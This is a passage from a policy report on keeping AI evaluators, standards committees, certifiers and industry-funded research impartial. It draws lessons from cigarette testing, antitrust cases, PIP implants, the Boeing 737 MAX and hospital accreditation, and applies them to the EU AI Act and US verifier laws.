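Evaluators who take no fee from developers, such as METR, still depend on them for access, so *V* isn't zero for them either. Adan and colleagues cite work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An invitation to test an unreleased model probably also helps an evaluator recruit staff and donors. Equity is another form of payment that a common fund wouldn't affect, and Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the leading companies.

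The chance that a softened report would be exposed also varies a lot between evaluations. Thousands of people can check whether a public model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but almost nobody can check a claim about an unreleased model or a company's internal research. Softened reports would therefore often be hardest to catch in the evaluations that depend most on a developer's goodwill.

Re-testing could help, but a second team can't repeat every AI evaluation as easily as a pollution reading. It can rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of a model and expect roughly the same score. But if the first evaluator spent three weeks looking for new ways around a safeguard and found none, and the second found two, the first may have been lenient or just unlucky. A bonus for matching the second team's result, like the one in Gujarat, might push evaluators towards routine tests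 that are easy to repeat.

Kalkar and colleagues would rely more on the process. Under their proposal, an evaluator would submit a plan in advance and get paid if qualified staff had followed it, with any changes documented and justified. A protected reserve would pay for replication and re-testing, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. They also advise against paying evaluators more for finding more failures, since that would reverse the bias.

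Even accurate reports may not change what developers do. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution after their audits became more truthful, but they were also the plants most likely to lose their power supply as a penalty. Few AI developers currently face a penalty like that for a bad evaluation, so better evaluators might produce more honest reports without making the models much safer.

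## How industry members shape the tests that standards bodies write

An evaluator with no reason to lie can still mislead the public if it runs a badly designed test. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because a second team using the same method will get much the same result. Committees at private organisations called standards bodies write many of these methods, and the companies that make a product often hold many of the committee seats.

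### How a standards committee works

Many US standards bodies follow procedures set by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit. Anyone with a direct and material interest in the subject may take part. A small group usually writes the draft, then the full committee votes on it and the public can comment. The committee has to consider every objection and try to resolve it. ANSI's definition of consensus requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity, and a common rule is that two thirds of those voting must approve.

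ANSI also asks committees to balance their membership across categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. By the traditional measure, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee.

A committee can meet this measure and still lean heavily towards industry. For example, a twelve-person committee writing a safety test for AI models might have four members from developers, four from software companies that build products on those developers' models, and four who are academics or consumer advocates. No category has more than a third of the seats. But the software companies, which count as users, may want cheap and quick testing as much as the developers. If these eight members agree, they have the two thirds they need even if the other four object. The losing side can appeal,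 but ANSI's appeals mostly concern whether the committee followed its procedures.

Standards bodies generally don't pay their experts, so who takes part depends partly on whose employer can cover their salary and travel. A large developer can easily spare an engineer for a few weeks a year, while a consumer group has to find a grant or drop other work.

In Europe, companies take part through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which belong to two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Individual experts write drafts in working groups. A draft then goes to a public enquiry and normally to a formal vote by the national bodies, with larger countries' votes counting for more. Consensus means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. EU law requires the European bodies to help small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups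 take part, but it sets no quota, and the European organisations that represent these groups have no vote.

A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, so its employees can take part from several countries without breaking any rules. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who watched people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions. "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager," the expert said.

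### Machine-tested cigarettes

ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes a cigarette test that suited manufacturers for decades. A machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. A pad traps the smoke particles, and the laboratory measures the tar and nicotine.

Manufacturers learned to put rows of tiny holes in cigarette filters. When the testing machine puffs, air comes in through the holes and dilutes the smoke, so the reading falls. But people tend to seek a certain amount of nicotine, so they take bigger and more frequent puffs from a weak cigarette, and their lips or fingers may cover some of the holes.

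Suppose half of each machine puff is air from the holes. The machine then draws about 17.5 millilitres of undiluted smoke a minute. A smoker who covers all the holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff every half-minute draws 110 millilitres a minute, more than six times as much. The difference in tar per cigarette would usually be smaller, because a cigarette smoked this hard burns down sooner. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested 100 brands with these larger puffs and covered holes, and measured 2 to 26 times as much tar as under the ISO method.

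In their 2001 article *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach used internal company documents that US lawsuits had made public to trace the tobacco industry's influence on ISO's tobacco standards. They found that CORESTA, the industry's research association, played a major role in determining the scientific evidence, and that it suggested standards ISO eventually adopted, including those for measuring tar and nicotine. Companies therefore influenced the standards long before anyone voted on them. An outsider who preferred another method would have needed a laboratory, and probably years of results, to compete.

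Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, disputes this account and accuses Bialous and Yach of relying on a few "highly selective quotations" from company memos. Baker had worked at British American Tobacco, but some of the history supports the objection. The basic puff dates from the 1930s, before CORESTA or ISO existed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US public agency, used almost the same test from 1967 and warned at the time that no machine could reproduce how people smoke. But the chemists who published the 1930s puff worked for a tobacco company, and in 1987 the FTC closed its own laboratory and left the testing to an industry laboratory. So a public agency can end up with the same faulty test, particularly if it starts from the industry's method.

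Rival manufacturers complained about Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette, whose filter had unusual channels that stayed open in the smoking machine but tended to close between a smoker's lips. The FTC concluded in 1983 that its test understated Barclay's tar. The rivals sold cigarettes with ordinary ventilation holes, so they had much less reason to complain about the weakness in the test that benefited them all.

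Most of the correction came from outside the ISO committee. Canada began requiring a second, more intense test in 2000. A 2001 review for the US National Cancer Institute found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the companies had deceived smokers about low-tar cigarettes. The FTC withdrew its guidance supporting the test in 2008, and Congress banned labels such as "light" in 2009. The EU's 2014 tobacco directive still used the older method to enforce its limit of ten milligrams of tar per cigarette. ISO did not publish its own standard for intense machine smoking until 2018.

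A committee with more public health researchers might have acted sooner, though this is hard to prove. No single machine setting can match how everyone smokes, but a fixed test lets laboratories compare brands under the same conditions. The harm came when people took the machine's reading as a measure of what they inhaled, a mistake that cigarette advertising encouraged. AI benchmarks carry a similar risk because a developer can tune a model to a known test.

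### When a rival can sue

Barclay's competitors complained to a regulator, but the US Supreme Court has explained in two cases when a company that loses sales because of a standard can sue.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device for boilers. The society, ASME, writes a boiler code that most US states had made law. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a version that included a short time delay.

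A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a discouraging reply. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

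The Court held 6–3 that ASME was liable under antitrust law, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The people involved had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believed they spoke for ASME. The Court described standards bodies as "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity" and expected that making them pay damages would lead them to supervise their volunteers better.

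*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) came closer to the problem of an industry majority. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many US governments adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic tubing for electrical wires, proposed that the code allow plastic as well as steel. An expert panel agreed, but a simple majority of members at the association's annual meeting could still reject the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubing, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. They spent more than $100,000, told their recruits where to sit and when to vote, and kept in touch by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

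Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules but not broken them. In court, Allied Tube argued that it had a right to petition government and that governments would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two. It reasoned that a private body full of market participants isn't a legislature, and that a company that uses its votes there to keep out a competitor can be liable for the sales that competitor loses in the market. Companies remained free to argue their case with accurate evidence and to lobby governments directly.

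The cases give a company good reason not to pack a meeting or twist an interpretation against a rival. The rival knows it has lost sales and can normally claim three times its losses. In 2004 Congress limited damages to actual losses for standards bodies that register with the government, but not for the companies that take part in them. The threat of a lawsuit gives much weaker protection against a test that is too easy for everyone. If every AI developer's model passes, none of them loses a sale, and a user harmed years later may never connect the harm to a committee's choice of method. That user would also need a different legal claim, because antitrust law protects competition, not product safety.

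### Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in workplaces, schools and courts, and leaves much of the detail to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Companies will assess most high-risk systems themselves, though outside certifiers will check some.

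JTC 21 has to settle questions that go beyond engineering. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights to be "acceptable", but does not specify how much risk that allows.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else was in a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages, for a total of 143.

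| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei were each represented by four current employees. Consultants complicate the count because they don't have to declare publicly which clients pay them to attend.

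Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every person's membership and acknowledges that some members don't advertise it. It sees no reason to expect a bias in who does, but that seems optimistic, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to mention a committee seat.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry was the majority, called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. That figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on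 inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission didn't explain in its reply who counts as independent or how many members answered.

The two counts may be closer than they look. Suppose the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 people whom Corporate Europe Observatory found. The industry and consultancy share would be 39 per cent if none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and about 68 per cent if all of them did. Only a published list of members could narrow this range much.

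A list of committee members still wouldn't show who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation have to present the position agreed in their own country. Other interests also hold some influential posts. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, only part of which concerns AI.

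Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would keep out AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to excluding companies, but it doesn't apply to publishing members' employers and consultants' clients. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

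### One standard finished

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut that lets a standard skip the formal vote if its public enquiry goes well. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time, but if a consumer group finds a weakness during the enquiry, the first version may take effect without a fix.

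The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, builds and checks its AI systems. The other standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as machinery, August 2028. The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and relies on a code of practice instead.

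In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changing its general rules on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four and help smaller firms take part.

### Do members' employers predict what a standard requires?

The best evidence from JTC 21 is a dispute over quality management. An expert who sat on both the European and the international AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. Adopting it would have suited companies that already followed it. But its definition of risk mainly covers risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert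 said the ISO definition would have allowed a company to balance human rights against profit.

The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. JTC 21 went through it line by line, kept the parts that fitted and wrote the rest of EN 18286 itself. The dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some people involved suspected that large companies welcomed the delay, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct proof of this.

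In this case, the members' employers indicated fairly well what they would propose, but not what the EU would accept, because the Commission could compare the proposal with a law and refuse to cite the proposal. According to the same expert, nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition of risk until the European committee took it up. An industry majority probably matters most where no outside body reviews the result, or where regulators simply adopt the industry's method, as they did with cigarettes.

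Companies on the same committee may want different things. A hospital supplier that buys AI models may want the firms that sell them to face demanding tests, and a certification company could earn more from requirements that need checking. White and Larsson (2025), two researchers at Lund University, argue that standards emerge from conflict and compromise between interests and don't inevitably serve a single cause. They still want more civil society groups and academics to take part.

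The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. He also said that standards bodies tend to focus on process instead of outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company might follow every required step for reducing bias in a hiring system and still sell one that discriminates. Process standards are convenient for providers, but standards bodies wrote them long before AI companies joined, so the focus on process doesn't prove that those companies caused it.

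A count of employers is therefore a reason for suspicion and can help identify which clauses to examine more closely, but it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. For JTC 21, better evidence could come from the drafts, comments and minutes, but these are on a platform that outsiders can't see.

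## Whether accreditation keeps test laboratories and certifiers impartial

Once a committee has written a test, the manufacturer usually pays someone to carry it out. Many industries rely on accreditation to keep laboratories and certifiers honest. AI policymakers are now borrowing the idea, although its record in other industries is mixed.

### How the chain works

Suppose a company wants to sell an electric heater. It pays a laboratory to test the heater and a certifier to decide whether the results meet the standard. An accreditor checks that both are competent and impartial, and a government may then accept certificates only from certifiers the accreditor has approved.

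Laboratories and certifiers generally pay their accreditors, just as their own clients pay them. Each EU country has a single national accreditor, which may not compete for customers, but an American laboratory can choose among several. An American accreditor can therefore lose customers by being strict, which is a mild version of the conflict of interest it is supposed to check for in laboratories and certifiers.

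The international standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. Its main rule, quoted by ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditor, is that a laboratory must not let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise its impartiality. The laboratory must also keep looking for threats to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them. The standard allows clients to pay the laboratory, and even a manufacturer's own laboratory can gain accreditation if it has safeguards. In principle, an AI developer's internal test team could therefore qualify. ACCREDIA notes that the standard omits "independence" from its list of words related to impartiality, although an earlier standard for another kind of certifier included it.

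ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products and services, is stricter. A certifier may not make the products it certifies or advise its clients on them. It also needs a formal mechanism, often a committee, to advise on threats to its impartiality. European Accreditation's *Question 44.6 ISO/IEC 17065* (2022) quotes the requirement that no single interest may predominate in this mechanism, with the certifier's own staff counting as one interest. Clients can have seats under the same limit. If managers ignore the committee's advice, the committee may go to the accreditor or a regulator.

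An accreditor checks whether a certifier follows these rules by reading its documents and visiting its offices. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an American accreditor, has separate columns for each. Another accreditor, PJLA (2024), suggests that a laboratory's managers can show their commitment to impartiality with a written policy, minutes of meetings about it, and records of staff training. Assessors also examine technical competence, for example by watching staff carry out a test.

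Accreditation can catch a laboratory with faulty equipment or untrained staff. It is less likely to catch one that keeps good records but softens its findings to please its largest client. Repeating the laboratory's measurements without warning, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would be a more direct check.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. According to FDAnews, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before the product left the market in 2010.

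EU law required PIP to get approval from a notified body, a certifier, usually private, that a government has designated to check products under EU rules. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. CMS Law's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that TÜV certified PIP's quality management system and the file describing the implant's design. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

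TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not order tests of finished implants or examine the company's business records, which might have exposed the fraud. A French appeal court later pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

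Courts have disagreed about how much of this was TÜV's fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice clarified what notified bodies have to do, but did not decide whether TÜV was liable (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). The court held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once evidence suggests that a device might break the rules.

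France's supreme court then overturned the 2015 ruling. In February 2021, in a separate case brought by more than 13,000 women, an appeal court held TÜV liable for the first time and ordered it to pay each woman €3,000 (Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal, 2021). In May 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent, although TÜV says the court rejected many other plaintiffs' claims. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* reports that in May 2023 the supreme court overturned all or part of three appeal courts' judgments and sent the case to Lyon.

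The clearest failure was one of scope, because TÜV's procedures didn't require it to test the implants women actually received. Courts have disagreed about whether it also failed to follow up warning signs. Their rulings depended on what TÜV should have checked, and don't establish that PIP's fees influenced it. The criminal courts treated TÜV as another victim of PIP's fraud. EU law on medical devices now requires surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

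An AI certifier could repeat TÜV's mistake by approving a developer's written safety process without testing the version of the model that customers use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it lets manufacturers such as Boeing choose some of their own employees to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and decides their promotions.

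Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, bad readings from one sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

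According to the House transportation committee's final report, published by its Democratic majority in September 2020, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees with FAA duties knew about this and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, nearly 40 per cent of respondents with FAA duties said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general also criticised the FAA's guidance and its communication with Boeing.

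Weak supervision was therefore a large part of the failure. The FAA handed over work on a system its own engineers didn't fully understand. Boeing's staff had plenty of technical competence, but the survey suggests that their salaries and careers also mattered.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegation was effective and should continue, with improvements. That conclusion is easier to accept for familiar parts, with which the FAA has decades of experience, than for new software. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom companies choose to do the delegated work, and made it an offence to interfere with that work.

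If a regulator relies on the results of an AI developer's internal safety team, that team is in much the same position as these Boeing employees. An embedded evaluator is at least employed by an organization other than the developer.

### Hospital inspections in the United States

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety rules to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it, or pay a private organisation whose inspections the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) accepts. These organisations are called accreditors, but their role is closer to a certifier's, because they inspect the hospitals themselves and CMS checks their work.

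The Joint Commission is the largest hospital accreditor in the United States. In 2015 it charged hospitals an average of about $18,000 per inspection, plus an annual fee, according to Advisory Board's *Are hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission better?* (2018).

The Joint Commission's *Board of Commissioners* lists 21 voting members, including representatives of the American Hospital Association and four medical and dental associations. Seven are public or at-large members. The chair announced by The Joint Commission (2024) was an executive at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. Such industry ties are fairly typical. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a new federal rule, says that most board members of accreditors have ties to facilities their organisations accredit, and that many hold senior jobs at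 one. The board of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection institute, was at least as close to its industry, but its inspections were still demanding.

CMS has tested accreditors more directly by sending state inspectors to facilities that an accreditor had recently inspected. The accreditor's inspection counts as a miss if the state inspectors find even one serious deficiency that it didn't report. In the 2019 financial year, 42 per cent of the hospital inspections checked were misses. Some of these may not have been the accreditor's fault, since a problem can arise between the two visits and the state inspectors can be wrong. The rate for home health agencies was only 8 per cent. Accreditors typically charge both kinds of facility, so the fee alone can't explain the high rate for hospitals.

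Some health care facilities told the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) that they knew when their supposedly unannounced inspections would happen, because the accreditor always came in the same week or month or let them rule out certain dates. Accreditors also sell advice, including mock inspections, to the facilities they judge. An accreditor could therefore benefit from inspecting leniently, which would make its advice look effective, or harshly, which might lead facilities to buy more of it. CMS asked for views on this in 2018 and received 128 comments. About half came from commenters who saw no conflict of interest, most of them accreditors or facilities that used their advice.

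From June 2027, the new rule will bar accreditors from selling a facility a mock inspection before its first real one or in the 12 months before a repeat (CMS, 2026). It will also keep accreditors' owners and employees away from inspections of facilities with which they or their immediate families have ties, according to a CMS (2026) summary. Accreditors that perform badly will have to publish a plan for improvement.

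It is harder to tell whether private accreditation makes patients safer. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study used more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals.

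| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's thresholds. The difference in medical deaths narrowly missed the threshold, but if accreditation caused it, there would be about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors.

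The study also compares two kinds of inspection, so it can't show what would happen without inspection. The two groups of hospitals were very different. About 93 per cent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and most were rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size and location but acknowledge that other differences could have affected the results. They expected better-resourced hospitals to choose accreditation, which would have made accreditation look more effective than it was.

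In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objects that accreditation won't improve every aspect of care and that studies should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. A broader review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies that reported better patient outcomes and five that didn't. Some of these studies compared hospitals that followed an accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that didn't, rather than comparing private inspectors with public ones.

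Weak supervision is the best documented of the possible failures here. CMS was measuring high rates of missed problems years before it tightened its rules. The sale of advice makes payment a plausible cause too, but inspectors could just as easily miss a deficiency because their visit was predictable or they were poorly trained.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses notified bodies, the same kind of certifier that approved PIP. They will check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, but not general-purpose models.

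Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. This goes further than AEF-1, whose rule on control doesn't mention competitors. A notified body and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or sell advice that would conflict with their judgement. These rules would prohibit the kind of consulting that hospital accreditors have sold.

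A national authority designates and monitors each notified body, and a country can have its national accreditor assess these bodies. But the provider still pays the notified body, and can usually choose any that is designated for that kind of system. Competition for clients could therefore still reward leniency, which the monitoring authority would have to notice. The provider has no such choice for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, because a public authority assesses those.

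The Act deals better with scope. For biometric systems, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documents. It can also see the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's tests are inadequate. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. The PIP case suggests that these powers will matter only if notified bodies use them before a scandal.

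### AIUC-1 and the accountants

Private certification has begun ahead of government action. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also arranges insurance against harm that agents cause.

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, that combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a technology company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related subjects such as privacy. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the agent itself. A bank considering a customer-service agent could learn whether the supplier protects the bank's data and whether a cleverly worded request can get the agent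 to reveal it.

In principle, the combination avoids PIP's gap between paperwork and product, and frequent tests make sense because a developer can change an agent after certification. The company still hires the accountant, but insurance might create a stronger reason to be strict, as it did in the early days of Underwriters Laboratories. That would happen only if whoever issues the certificate or sets its terms loses money when a certified agent causes harm. AIUC also has a commercial interest in getting many companies to adopt its standard.

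Desai mainly criticizes the White House accord's promise of outside auditors because it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring either a demanding expert or a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work.

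The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter definitions would probably bring Schellman business, and could exclude small research groups that test models well but have never sought accreditation. Desai does accept that neither technical evaluators nor auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Readers can also easily check the criticism of the accord against the accord's text, whatever Schellman might gain from it.

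### State-licensed verifiers

Several American laws and bills would have a government decide who is qualified. Kalkar and colleagues compare them in a November 2026 paper. The measures mostly concern independent verification organisations, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as licensed, expert-led bodies that assess whether an AI system meets specific criteria.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who decides which bodies qualify | Whether developers must use one |
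|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | A state operations agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | The state consumer protection department | No; pilot with up to five bodies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Not specified | Yes, large developers, yearly from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | The state attorney general | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | The US institute | Audits twice a year |
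| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | The US Commerce Department | Yes, very large developers, twice a year |

The Illinois law is enforceable, but it has a gap similar to the accord's. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, yet it doesn't name anyone to decide whether they are. Ohio's bill, by contrast, would let the attorney general withdraw a licence from a body that lost its independence or used outdated methods, but developers could choose not to use licensed bodies.

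Some of the incentives in these measures carry risks. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result to support its defence in a civil case, which gives developers a reason both to volunteer and to look for the most lenient verifier on the list. The federal discussion draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might persuade more of them to take on risky work, but it would also rule out negligence claims like those that women with PIP implants brought against TÜV.

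Kalkar and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, propose a fuller system. A designation body would license verifiers for particular kinds of work, so one approved to test AI tutors couldn't automatically test a company's cyber defences. The body wouldn't do evaluations itself. It would re-examine a sample of the verifiers' work, including some chosen at random, and could suspend verifiers whose work was seriously deficient. Verifiers couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate. A separate fund would assign and pay them, and a company could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest but couldn't pick the replacement.

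Under one proposal, a result would apply only to the version and use the verifier had tested, so a developer couldn't present it as approval of a whole family of models. Under another, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion if a company withheld information.

Most of the bodies this system needs don't exist yet, and neither do agreed criteria for accrediting AI evaluators. Under one proposal, accreditation would start with what can already be checked, such as expertise and record-keeping, and add requirements as testing methods improve. Until then, a licence could show that a verifier followed its own procedures competently, but it would be much weaker evidence that those procedures can find a dangerous model.

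## Whether firms can fund a research centre without setting its agenda

AI verifiers depend on tests that researchers have already developed, and companies pay for some of that research. A company that funds research can affect what evaluators later know how to look for, even if every study it pays for is honest. Two American research institutes funded by industries whose products they studied turned out very differently.

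### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954, as evidence mounted that cigarettes cause lung cancer, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded them to fund science and use it to sow doubt rather than shun it. The committee hired its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, from a foundation that the sugar industry had created to fund research supporting its position (*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*).

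The council chose projects in two ways. A board of outside scientists judged ordinary grant applications, and much of the money went to respectable work on subjects such as genetics and immunology. These researchers mostly didn't share the companies' public doubts about smoking. In a survey of scientists the council funded in 1989, most of the 77 who replied believed that smoking was an addiction that caused serious disease.

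The other projects, known as "special projects", bypassed the scientific board. Tobacco companies' lawyers picked them partly for their value in lawsuits, because a scientist who studied other possible causes of lung cancer, such as heredity or stress, might make a useful witness. Lawyers were also close to the industry's science outside the council. In the early 1990s, a lawyer from a firm that defended tobacco companies worked at Philip Morris as a vice-president for regulatory affairs. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes his frequent correspondence with a company scientist who was building a relationship with a research institute in Thailand.

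The council funded relatively little research on the questions a public health agency would probably have asked first, such as how much disease cigarettes caused and how to help people quit. One grantee who did study the harm from smoke, Freddy Homburger, found that it gave hamsters cancer of the larynx. He later said the council had pressed him to describe the tumours in milder terms and then stopped his funding.

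Most grantees never faced that kind of pressure, because their subjects didn't threaten anyone. But the companies could point to all this research as a sign that they took the problem seriously and that the science was unsettled. A 1998 legal settlement required the council to dissolve, and a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

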